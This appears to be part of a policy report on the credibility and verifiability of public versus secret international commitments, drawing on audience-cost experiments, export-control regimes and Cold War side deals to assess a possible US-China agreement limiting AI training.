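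In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, Takei (2024) asked 1,203 Americans to judge how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge invented cases that differ at random in several features, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Both public and private threats made respondents think the country more likely to stand firm. Public threats did so more, though Takei calls the difference small. The effect of going public also varied with conditions inside the threatening country, as one would expect if domestic punishment makes public threats believable. Takei set out to examine two such conditions, how hawkish the public was and how unpopular the leader was.

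This result fits Kurizaki's argument that private threats can work, and it is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Fearon's model, in which a private threat conveys no information. But respondents were judging a hypothetical threat. They had nothing to lose by believing it, and it did not follow a month of other threats, as a real one might.

The second experiment directly tested whether people in a threatened country expect the rival's citizens to punish their own leader. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, gave 1,404 Americans a scenario set in 2035 in which Country A objects to an American military base in neighbouring Country B. Country A's leader either makes no threat or threatens to remove the base by force. Respondents also read that Country A was either a democracy or a dictatorship. They said how likely an attack was, learned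 that Country A had not attacked, and then said whether they thought its people approved of their leader.

| Country A's government | Change in share expecting an attack after a threat | Change in share who think its people approve, after an empty threat |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +21.8 points | −27.1 points |
| Dictatorship | +23.7 points | −30.0 points |

Americans thus expected foreign citizens to punish a bluff about equally under both kinds of government. The gaps between the two rows are well within what chance could produce, but with around 350 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the results are still compatible with perceived audience costs about 7 points higher for democracies.

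### What this means for a promise from Beijing

The Americans in the 2026 experiment did not assume that Chinese leaders can break their word without consequences just because nobody can vote them out. An American official who distrusts China could use that assumption to argue against any public AI promise from Beijing, and it is consistent with Fearon's suggestion that democracies signal more credibly. But Takei and colleagues cite several experiments in China suggesting that citizens there do think less of leaders who back down.

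The result removes one reason to dismiss a Chinese promise, but it is a weak reason to believe one. Respondents said whether the people of Country A would disapprove, not whether that disapproval could hurt a dictator. They were also judging a threat, and citizens who would punish a failed threat may not mind a broken promise of restraint.

The experiment also did not test the opposite case, in which Chinese officials judge an American promise. Historical work gives some reason to doubt that making such a promise public would do much to convince them. Historians have found little sign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took American domestic politics seriously, even though audience costs are supposed to have made John F. Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba in 1962 convincing. If Chinese leaders view American politics the same way, an American president gains less than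 expected from a public promise.

Signals that rely on spending money may be even less effective. Takei and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2016 experiment by Kai Quek, in which more determined participants were more likely to pay to show their determination, but observers did not find them any more credible.

### When the broken promise is one of restraint

A few experiments more closely resemble an AI safety agreement because they test a leader's promise to hold back. Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans think worse of a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Quek found something similar in 2017 for a broken commitment to peace. When Takei and Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in 2023, however, the effect did not appear. With so few studies and one failed replication, the evidence that voters would enforce a promise of restraint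 is weak.

Research on trade agreements gives a little more reason for caution. In a 2014 survey experiment, Stephen Chaudoin told some respondents that a trade restriction would break an international agreement. The breach mattered mainly to people without strong opinions on trade, while those with firm views hardly reacted. By analogy, breaking an AI agreement would have the least effect on the opinions of people who already want their country to race ahead or to stop, and the most effect on those who have not thought much about the issue. The second group may be large now, but it is not the group most likely to notice a violation.

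Foreign opinion might help hold governments to their commitments where domestic voters don't. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, surveyed 1,515 American adults. Each read about a large military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan, but only half read that it departed from the country's earlier commitment, to a peaceful rise in China's case and to military restraint in Japan's. Comparing the two halves therefore separates the effect of the broken commitment from the effect of the build-up itself.

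Mentioning China's earlier commitment lowered the share of American respondents who thought they would believe its future promises by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the fall was 5 points and not statistically significant. Americans thus seem to hold a rival to its word more strictly than an ally. If people in other countries do the same, citizens of American allies might forgive a broken American promise on AI more readily than Chinese citizens would.

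Although the breach damaged the offender's reputation, reading about it had no clear effect on respondents' willingness to work with either government. This is mildly encouraging for AI diplomacy, since two governments that distrust each other can still have an incident channel, but it also means that the penalty for a breach is smaller than one might infer from the 18 points.

This foreign penalty does not apply to a secret promise. People in the control group saw the same build-up but judged it less harshly because nobody had told them about the commitment. Third countries would be in the same position if Beijing and Washington privately agreed on a training limit and one of them broke it.

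Citizens may also object to the secrecy itself. Rachel Myrick's experiments on American foreign policy, published in 2020, suggest that this objection is fairly weak, because people care more about whether a policy succeeds than about whether the government hid it. The finding is less reassuring for a leader considering a secret AI agreement than for one planning a secret military operation, because a successful operation has a visible result, while a successful safety agreement prevents accidents that no one sees. If the agreement became public, the government would have to defend its concessions without being able to show what they had achieved.

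### What the White House believed during the Berlin crisis

Surveys can show how citizens react to a paragraph of text, but governments decide what to believe using cables, speeches, intelligence reports and troop movements, often all in the same week. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) studies how they did this during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. The crisis began when Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers withdraw from West Berlin, and it included the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. Throughout, American officials had to guess whether the Soviet Union would fight.

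Katagiri and Min digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents showing what Soviet officials said in public, what they told Americans in private, and how the White House judged Soviet resolve. No one could code so much text consistently by hand, so they used statistical learning, in which a program finds patterns in some documents and uses them to classify others. With records of public statements, private statements and material actions over time, they could estimate how much each changed the White House's assessments. Min has explained that they wanted to avoid the cherry-picking that historical case studies and formal models both allow.

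Actions influenced the White House more than either private or public statements did. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, the reverse of what the conjoint experiment found.

Katagiri and Min argue that officials had more information than they could process, and that private messages gave Moscow a more precise signal than noisy public statements did. That seems plausible, since a public speech has to serve several audiences and a private message can be written for its intended recipient. It would also explain the disagreement with the survey, where every respondent read a single clear threat without the noise that weakens public statements in practice. The two samples differed too. Officials who deal with the same counterparts for years may learn to give weight to what those people say in private, but survey respondents have no such history.

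Katagiri and Min provide the best evidence so far that private diplomacy changes minds at the top of a government. Their evidence covers one crisis, seen from the American side. It shows what the White House believed, but officials can be persuaded by a private message that is false. A Soviet diplomat who sounded determined over lunch, for example, may have been bluffing. A government deciding whether to rely on a promise therefore benefits from being convinced only if the promise is true.

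The finding about actions is harder to apply to AI. In Berlin, tanks and barriers were visible, and the question was whether Moscow would act. A government that promises to limit training cannot easily show that it is holding back. It would have to take some other visible step, such as opening a data centre to inspectors, for its conduct to count for more than its words.

### Why historians rarely find audience costs

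If voters punish bluffing as the surveys suggest, leaders should fear that punishment, and records of past crises should show it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for evidence of this fear in crises after 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, Cuba and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Marc Trachtenberg reached much the same conclusion a year later after examining about a dozen crises between great powers.

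This is partly because leaders seldom make the sort of threat the theory requires. They prefer to keep their options open, so they warn of unspecified "grave consequences" or promise to respond in a way they will choose. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threats that created a commitment the threatening state did not already have. A leader who has made a vague threat can later say that it did not cover the opponent's action, or that some minor measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, fulfilled it.

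The public also cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public was already hawkish and had often pushed for the threat, so it is hard to tell whether people were angry about the inconsistency or about the retreat itself.

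Obama warned Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross "a red line", but called off a military strike the following year after the weapons had been used. Wu (2017) notes in *Bargaining in Public* that Obama faced some criticism but little punishment, because neither Congress nor the public wanted another war in the Middle East. Wu contrasts this with Richard Nixon's response in 1970 to a Soviet submarine base being built at Cienfuegos, Cuba. The Nixon administration let a little information reach the press, then told officials not to confirm the story or raise it in meetings abroad. Moscow and Washington reached an agreement without a public confrontation.

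Defenders of audience costs argue, with good reason, that the historical record tends to understate the effect. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for breaking a promise will not make promises they expect to break, so the punishment goes unobserved in the cases where it would be most severe. An opponent may also give way early to a leader who clearly cannot back down, leaving no crisis for historians to study. Kenneth Schultz set out this problem in 2001, and Takei and colleagues give it as a reason to prefer experiments.

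This explains why leaders are rarely punished, but not why they rarely mention the danger. A president who avoids a public threat for fear of the voters should at some point say so to an adviser, and the adviser may write it down. Schultz suggested looking for such traces, and Snyder and Borghard did. They accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because such bluffs are bad policy. Their reading seems stronger for the crises they examined, but archives can't settle the question for crises that never happened.

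Wu's model complicates comparisons of public and private promises in the historical record. Leaders choose how much publicity to give a threat, and the model predicts that very accountable leaders will often choose less than moderately accountable ones. If public and private promises hold at different rates, the reason may therefore be the kind of leader who makes each, rather than publicity itself.

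The historians' observation about vagueness is probably their most useful one for AI agreements. A government that fears being held to a public limit on training can, instead of refusing to sign, ask for wording such as "appropriate safeguards", which no voter or foreign government could show it had breached. If the selection argument is correct, this is more likely, because the leaders most afraid of punishment have the most reason to weaken the text. Publicity would then lead governments to make promises that they keep because the promises require very little.

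### What nobody has tested

None of these studies concerns an agreement about AI. Governments are unlikely to open their records of recent AI talks for decades, and an equivalent of the Berlin study would need those records. A survey experiment would be far easier. Researchers could tell some respondents that their government had published a promise to limit AI training, tell others that it had made the promise secretly, and then tell both groups that it had broken the promise. Running the same survey in the United States and China would show whether people in either country care whether the promise was public. Officials would be better respondents than ordinary citizens, but few will answer, and small samples make modest effects hard to detect.

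Even a well-designed survey would leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is detecting a breach. Respondents in the experiments described here learn for certain what the leader did, so they don't have to find the hidden data centre or decide whether to believe a leaked document. In the earlier inequality, these experiments help to estimate *c*, the loss if others detect a breach, but only by setting *p*, the chance of detection, to 1.

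## Export control deals made with little publicity

Governments have far more experience promising to withhold technology from others than promising to limit AI. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. One country's controls achieve little if buyers can turn to another supplier, so governments have coordinated them since the early Cold War, often in private. Unlike the survey experiments, these deals show whether governments kept real promises made with little publicity, and how anyone found out when they didn't.

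| Arrangement | Open to the public | Kept private | How breaches or disputes came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Members' own export rules | Committee lists and debates | A whistleblower, police, intelligence agencies |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Guidelines, from 1978 | Meetings, notices of refused sales | Intelligence agencies, announced reactor sales |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | Common control lists | Members' reports on licences and sales | Members compare reports |
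| US-Dutch-Japanese understanding, 2023 | Each country's own rules | The terms of the bargain | Company statements, sales figures, press reports |

### CoCom and the submarine propellers

From January 1950, officials from the United States and its allies met in Paris to agree on what their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, China. Their group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), had no treaty or charter. In an unclassified paper, the CIA called it a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law.

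Outsiders knew that CoCom existed, but its members kept their debates and common lists confidential. They probably did this more to avoid criticism from voters than to keep information from Moscow, which could learn from refused orders what the West would not sell. France and Italy had large communist parties that would have attacked their governments for enforcing an American-led embargo. Exporters still needed to know the rules, so members published national lists based on the confidential ones.

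CoCom decided by unanimity, so any member could block an exception to the embargo, but CoCom could not punish a member that departed from the agreed controls. In 1957 Britain openly stopped applying stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union, and most other allies followed. Day-to-day compliance depended on each country's licensing office and customs service. The Paris headquarters could not check their work. The National Academies found that in 1983 it lacked adequate staff, space and equipment.

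The best-known breach began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. The companies described simpler equipment, which the rules allowed, on their licence applications. Hitori Kumagai, who had worked on the deal for a trading company, wrote to CoCom about it in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The truth came out only in 1987, after Washington had pressed the Japanese and Norwegian governments with its own evidence.

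Japan's government broke its promise without deciding to. A company deceived the licensing office, and officials then believed the company a second time. A government that promised to limit AI training could fail in the same way if it relied on what its developers told it.

The public scandal had much more effect than Kumagai's private letter. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the parent company's two most senior executives resigned. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the disclosure had weakened the American campaign for looser export controls. A later National Academies study found that export controls became a major public concern in Japan for the first time. Within about three years, the Japanese government seemed committed to a far more rigorous and visible system. This fits the idea that publicity makes a breach more damaging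 to those responsible, although here the publicity came years after the machines had arrived.

### What publication changed for nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting privately in London. The Soviet Union was one of them, so this is a rare case of Cold War rivals quietly agreeing to restrict their exports. The group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, soon agreed on guidelines for what to ask of buyers, such as a promise not to build nuclear explosives and acceptance of international inspections.

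French officials in particular wanted the talks kept quiet. France had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not want to appear to take orders from Washington. The suppliers also had reason to expect that developing countries would call them a cartel, as many did once the meetings became known.

The International Atomic Energy Agency published the guidelines in 1978 at the suppliers' request. Other exporters could then adopt the same rules without joining the group, and critics could compare them with actual sales. The complaints about a cartel continued, and nobody gained the power to inspect the suppliers themselves.

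The published guidelines still needed regular review, however, and the group did not meet again until 1991. In the meantime, Iraq bought equipment for a nuclear weapons programme from companies in several member countries. Much of it was industrial machinery that the guidelines did not cover. Members agreed on a second set of guidelines for such goods in 1992.

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, the guidelines already barred new reactor sales to countries that, like Pakistan, kept some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. China later agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, arguing that an agreement from before it joined covered them. Other governments could object because the guidelines were public, but they could not check China's claim because the older agreement's terms had not been published, and China built the reactors.

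### Public lists and private reports under Wassenaar

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later with a wider membership that included Russia. Its members publish their common control lists but report to each other in confidence, including about certain licences they have refused. If another member approves essentially the same sale within three years, it is supposed to tell the others. Sharing refusals makes it harder for a buyer to find a laxer government. Confidentiality protects commercial secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how often members approve sales that others have refused.

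Unlike CoCom members, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto each other's sales, but they need consensus to change its control lists. Allen and Benson (2023) noted in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that after other members restricted exports to Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, Russia made clear it would veto any changes. A government that wanted new controls on chipmaking therefore had to arrange them outside the Arrangement.

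### The chip equipment understanding of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States stopped its companies from selling China the machines used to make advanced chips, including those that train AI models. It acted first and alone, which was risky. American companies dominated several types of equipment, but Dutch and Japanese companies made almost all of the world's lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Allen and Benson, then both at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but might need only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

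The United States reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on 27 January 2023, but none of the three governments published a text. According to Fortune (2023), the White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed that Dutch and Japanese officials had come for talks but declined to say whether there was a deal. A month later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) observed that the Dutch government's silence was worrying investors in ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chinas Access* had already reported some of the terms, citing an unnamed person familiar with them.

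The three governments probably kept quiet mainly because they feared China, which has often used trade restrictions to punish other governments. Allen and Benson thought they hoped that saying little would make retaliation less likely. They suggested that the White House would have liked a signing ceremony but respected its allies' wish for secrecy. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because the governments had not settled every detail.

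Because the deal had no text, each ally could also present its rules as its own decision. Japan's trade minister said the Japanese controls were not aimed at any particular country, and the Dutch regulation does not name China.

### Working out the terms from outside

Allen and Benson tried to reconstruct the deal in March 2023, before either ally had published its rules, starting with what Washington would have asked for. The American rules banned selling Chinese companies 11 types of equipment useful only for advanced chips, and banned selling more ordinary equipment to any Chinese factory that made such chips. The allies could ruin this policy by selling replacements for the American machines, so a promise not to do so was almost certainly part of the deal.

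The harder question was which lithography machines the deal covered. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government had refused to let ASML sell it to China since 2019. The next kind, called immersion lithography, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The Wassenaar list covers machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines met neither criterion, because their wavelength is right at the limit and the official formula for feature size ignores the common technique of printing a layer in several passes. A new deal had to go beyond Wassenaar to achieve anything, and immersion machines were the obvious ones to add.

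Allen and Benson found another clue in Dutch law. European Union rules let a member state control unlisted goods that may help a country build weapons of mass destruction, and American officials had publicly and repeatedly stressed that advanced chips helped China simulate nuclear explosions. Allen and Benson read this emphasis partly as a hint to the Dutch government, whose coalition had a thin majority and would have found it convenient to act without a vote in parliament.

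Allen and Benson's predictions mostly matched the published rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for newer immersion machines and a few other tools that September. Their guess about the legal basis was less accurate, because the Dutch government relied on a different article of the EU regulation, which allows controls for reasons of public security. People who knew the terms had told Allen and Benson that the deal covered both advanced lithography and replacements for American machines, so they were not relying on deduction alone. Analysts without such contacts would have had to be more tentative.

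### What the gaps between the rules revealed

The three sets of rules did not match. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) distinguishes controls on listed goods, on particular buyers, on particular uses and on services such as repairs. The United States used all four kinds against Chinese chipmakers, but its allies relied mostly on lists. An American company could not sell an ordinary etching machine to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, but a Japanese competitor often could if the machine was not on Japan's list.

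The controls on lithography also had a gap, because the Dutch rules of 2023 left out two older immersion models, which Chinese companies kept buying. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of these models to advanced Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024. That December the United States extended its controls on foreign-made equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. In April 2025 the Dutch government added more measuring and inspection equipment to its own control list.

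Outsiders could see all these differences in the published rules, but without knowing the terms of the understanding, they could not tell which of them broke it. The Dutch government may have promised to stop only the newer machines, in which case it kept its word from the start. It may instead have promised more and taken over nineteen months to deliver, or promised nothing more until the United States forced it to.

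Licensing decisions were harder to see than the rules. Allen and Benson warned that the Dutch government could switch from judging applications case by case to refusing nearly all of them without announcing the change. One licensing decision became public only because ASML disclosed, on 1 January 2024, that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two models of its lithography machines to China. Listed companies have to tell investors about such setbacks, and this requirement helped outsiders monitor a deal that its parties would not discuss.

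The understanding held in that both allies adopted controls and later tightened them. But the controls took effect slowly enough that Chinese chipmakers had months to stock up before the Dutch rules applied, and China accounted for almost half of ASML's sales of new machines in the third quarter of 2023. The governments needed that time to draft and publish regulations, so making the deal public would not have shortened the delay and might have set off the buying sooner.

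### From quiet talks to the MATCH Act

By 2026 some members of Congress wanted to replace this kind of diplomacy with a public deadline. 葉 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would give allies 150 days to match American controls. If they did not, their companies would face penalties and limits on access to the American market. Gore-Langton (2026) explained in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the bill would let the United States stop ASML from selling or servicing its less advanced machines in China. Those machines account for about a fifth of the company's expected revenue.

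The Dutch reaction was angry and public. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The bill's supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported in early December that one senator thought it needed amending first and might have to wait until the new year.

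This looks a lot like Kurizaki's model, in which a government yields more easily to a private demand because it avoids public humiliation. The Dutch government accepted restrictions in 2023 that it could present as its own, but in 2026 it refused to accept restrictions as an order from Washington. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because the bill would also require much more than the 2023 rules did, and a Dutch government might have refused it in private too.

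Keeping the agreement quiet may also have contributed to the dispute. The Dutch cabinet has been trying to persuade Congress that the existing restrictions are enough. Its case would be stronger if it could show that it had met published terms.

In June, ASML also denied an American accusation that one of its most advanced machines had reached China. Nobody has published evidence for the accusation. These machines are among the largest and most complicated in any factory, only ASML makes them, and they need regular servicing. If allies can disagree about where one of them is, rivals would find it much harder to agree about what a data centre has been computing.

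### The San Francisco Declaration

The most recent of these pacts, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, is public. The United States and nine partners signed the declaration, which is about protecting AI supply chains, on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to reduce reliance on China for chips and AI.

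The signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies, such as materials and manufacturing methods that would give a hostile power a military advantage, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposed five working groups. The US State Department's account describes these categories in general terms and mentions no product list, deadlines or inspections. The declaration is nearly the reverse of the 2023 understanding, which had no text but led to detailed rules that companies had to obey. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have already faulted the wider group for being non-binding and unfocused.

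Publicity brought the hostile reaction that the three governments had hoped to avoid in 2023. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle". Such criticism is easy to make, however, and a vague text gives Beijing less to retaliate against than a ban on particular machines would.

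The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June but was not among the first signatories of the declaration. An American official expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign the following week, according to the Korean report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026).

### Could rivals use the same method?

Governments kept many of their export control promises without a treaty, and sometimes without any written agreement, which is encouraging for quiet diplomacy. But they did so under conditions that an AI safety agreement between rivals would mostly lack.

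First, each government had to publish rules for its own companies. Rivals could partly copy this. China and the United States might privately agree on a limit, then each pass a domestic law requiring a licence for training above a certain scale. Other governments could then compare the two laws, as analysts compared the Dutch and Japanese rules. But a licensing law mainly restrains private companies, and either government could exempt its own military and intelligence laboratories, perhaps in a classified order. Exports also leave traces that training does not, because customs services record the machines that cross a border and sellers report the revenue.

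Rivals would also have different reasons to cheat than allies do. When a Dutch company sells China a restricted machine, the Netherlands gains some revenue and the United States loses some of its advantage over China, but the Netherlands and the United States remain allies with many other reasons to cooperate. If China or the United States secretly broke a mutual limit on training, it would gain an advantage over the rival that had limited its own training in return. In the terms of the earlier inequality, *g* is larger for rivals, and they have no alliance at stake to raise *c*.

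Secrecy would also serve a different purpose in a pact between Washington and Beijing. In 2023 the parties were hiding their terms mainly from China, the target of the deal. Washington and Beijing would be the main targets of their own pact and would both know its terms, so secrecy would hide the terms from legislators, allies and the public, who are the people most likely to notice a breach that the other side missed.

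The closest precedent for an AI deal between rivals is the London meetings of 1975, where American and Soviet officials agreed to limit their nuclear exports. Neither side gave up any weapons, and both wanted fewer nuclear powers. An American-Chinese promise to keep the most dangerous AI tools away from terrorists would resemble that bargain much more than a limit on either country's own training would. It would also be easier to check in one respect, since a company that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download cannot hide that it did.

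## Secret side letters in arms control

The nuclear exporters who met in London limited what other countries could buy. A government that limits its own weapons gives up more, so it has more reason to hide the concession from voters and allies. Governments have hidden such concessions in several ways, from a spoken assurance known to nine Americans to a confidential document whose existence both sides announced. How well the secrecy worked depended heavily on whom they kept it from.

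### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that Washington remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange. President Kennedy replied with a formal letter offering not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left. He also sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would go too.

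The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, has reprinted Dobrynin's cable from that night. Robert Kennedy told him that removing the missiles would take four to five months and that the president could say nothing about it in public, because NATO's council had formally approved the bases and announcing a unilateral withdrawal would "seriously tear apart NATO". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later recalled a further condition, that the assurance would become void if Moscow ever mentioned it. That gave the Soviet government a strong reason to stay silent, at least until the missiles had gone.

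Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. In his private *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he wrote that his public proposals had taken into account Kennedy's agreement on the Turkish bases. Dobrynin delivered the letter on 29 October, and Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy feared that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He gave his word instead, named two other officials who could confirm the promise, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier spoken promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. In terms of secret reassurance theory, he withheld the evidence that would have made his promise most believable to Moscow.

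Robert Kennedy's account of this meeting is almost the opposite of Dobrynin's. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he wrote that there could never be "any kind of a deal" over the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin said he understood this. The same day, he also wrote up the 27 October meeting in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962). He therefore added two memos to the American files on the day he kept a Soviet letter out of them. A researcher with only the American papers could easily have concluded that there was no deal.

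### How Moscow could tell, and what secrecy cost

Moscow could see whether Washington had kept its unsigned promise to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Turkey's foreign minister announced in January 1963 that his government had accepted the withdrawal. The State Department told its embassies not to help the press photograph the dismantling, but advised against stopping anyone from photographing the trucks that carried the missiles away, because too much mystery would attract attention. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, according to a note in the National Security Archive's collection on the withdrawal (2023). The removal was completed just under six months after the promise, slightly later than Robert Kennedy had estimated.

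Washington had a harder time checking the Soviet side of the bargain because Fidel Castro refused to admit UN inspectors. American aircraft could photograph the large missiles as they left, but the Soviet Union had also brought nearly a hundred smaller nuclear weapons to Cuba and had promised to leave them there. Washington did not know about these weapons, so it could not have demanded their removal. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) recounts that Moscow's envoy decided in November that leaving them would be a dangerous mistake.

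Keeping the secret made the American promise harder and more expensive to carry out. Turkey had accepted the Jupiter missiles under a formal agreement and saw them as a sign that the United States would defend it. American officials could not explain the real reason for the withdrawal, so they presented it as modernisation and offered submarines in the Mediterranean to replace the missiles. Turkey's generals still hesitated. Washington sped up deliveries of fighter-bombers, sent a submarine to the port of Izmir, and let its negotiator discuss up to $150 million of military equipment instead of the planned $120 million. It also had to remove the Jupiters in Italy, which the deal did not cover, because removing only those in Turkey would have looked suspicious.

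The secret was less secure than Washington hoped. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that almost everyone Henry Kissinger spoke to in Rome in January 1963 believed there had been a deal. Some had noticed that the withdrawal had a deadline of 1 April. When Italy's prime minister asked Kennedy directly, Kennedy denied it. The secretaries of state and defence told Congress that there had been no deal, but at least one senator still believed there had been one. Those who suspected a deal were right but could not prove it. Castro found out by accident in the spring of 1963, when Khrushchev read aloud to him from a document that mentioned the missiles in Turkey.

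### What Americans believed for a quarter of a century

Kennedy also promoted a false account of how the crisis ended. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how he misled three former presidents by telephone, then helped a friend write an article for *The Saturday Evening Post*. The article popularised a remark attributed to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, that the two sides were eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow "just blinked". It also accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting to trade American bases for Cuban ones, an idea Kennedy had adopted. Kennedy pencilled in a line comparing Stevenson's position to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

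Officials who did not know about the trade drew lessons from this incomplete story. About two weeks after the crisis, a Pentagon office wrote a long study concluding that the Soviet Union had backed down because it faced "serious military action". American military threats did matter, and Khrushchev might not have settled without them. But anyone who relied on the study would have thought that firmness had worked without a concession. It is hard to say how much this belief influenced later decisions, since American officials had other reasons to value firmness.

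Robert Kennedy's diary described the secret trade that helped end the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States promised to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter, cut the passage from *Thirteen Days*, the 1969 book based on the diary. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, described the promise in 1988, and Sorensen admitted the edit at a conference in Moscow the next year. By then, the Jupiters had been gone for more than 25 years. The United States had kept its promise, but hiding it misled a generation of Americans about how to negotiate with a nuclear rival.

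### What Congress did not know about SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks led to two American-Soviet agreements in May 1972, together called SALT I. One limited missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, was a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A launcher here is a silo or submarine tube that holds one missile. According to the text posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement froze submarine launchers at the number in service or under construction but let each side build more to replace older ones.

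A protocol allowed the United States to increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710 if it retired 54 old Titan missiles on land. The Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950 by retiring 210 older launchers.

Negotiators struggled to decide which Soviet submarines the 740 should cover. The older boats included the nuclear-powered H class and the diesel-powered G class. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, said the figure would be acceptable to the United States if it included the missiles on both classes. He warned the Soviet side that the Senate would otherwise reject the deal. In the final text, the 740 covered only nuclear-powered submarines, so old missiles on the G class did not count. "Modern" missiles would count on any submarine, but the protocol did not define "modern".

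Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972 without knowing about two further understandings. Nixon had assured the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in writing that the United States had no plans to use its right to 54 more submarine launchers. Kissinger and Dobrynin had also agreed on a definition of "modern" that covered the types of missile the Soviet Union had put on nuclear submarines since 1965. A new missile designed only for diesel submarines might therefore have escaped the limit, and the G-class diesel submarines had room for about 70.

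Members of Congress thought they were approving limits of 710 submarine-launched missiles for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of 240. Under Nixon's assurance, the American figure would stay at 656. If the Soviet Union exploited the definition, its own figure could reach about 1,020, for a lead of 364.

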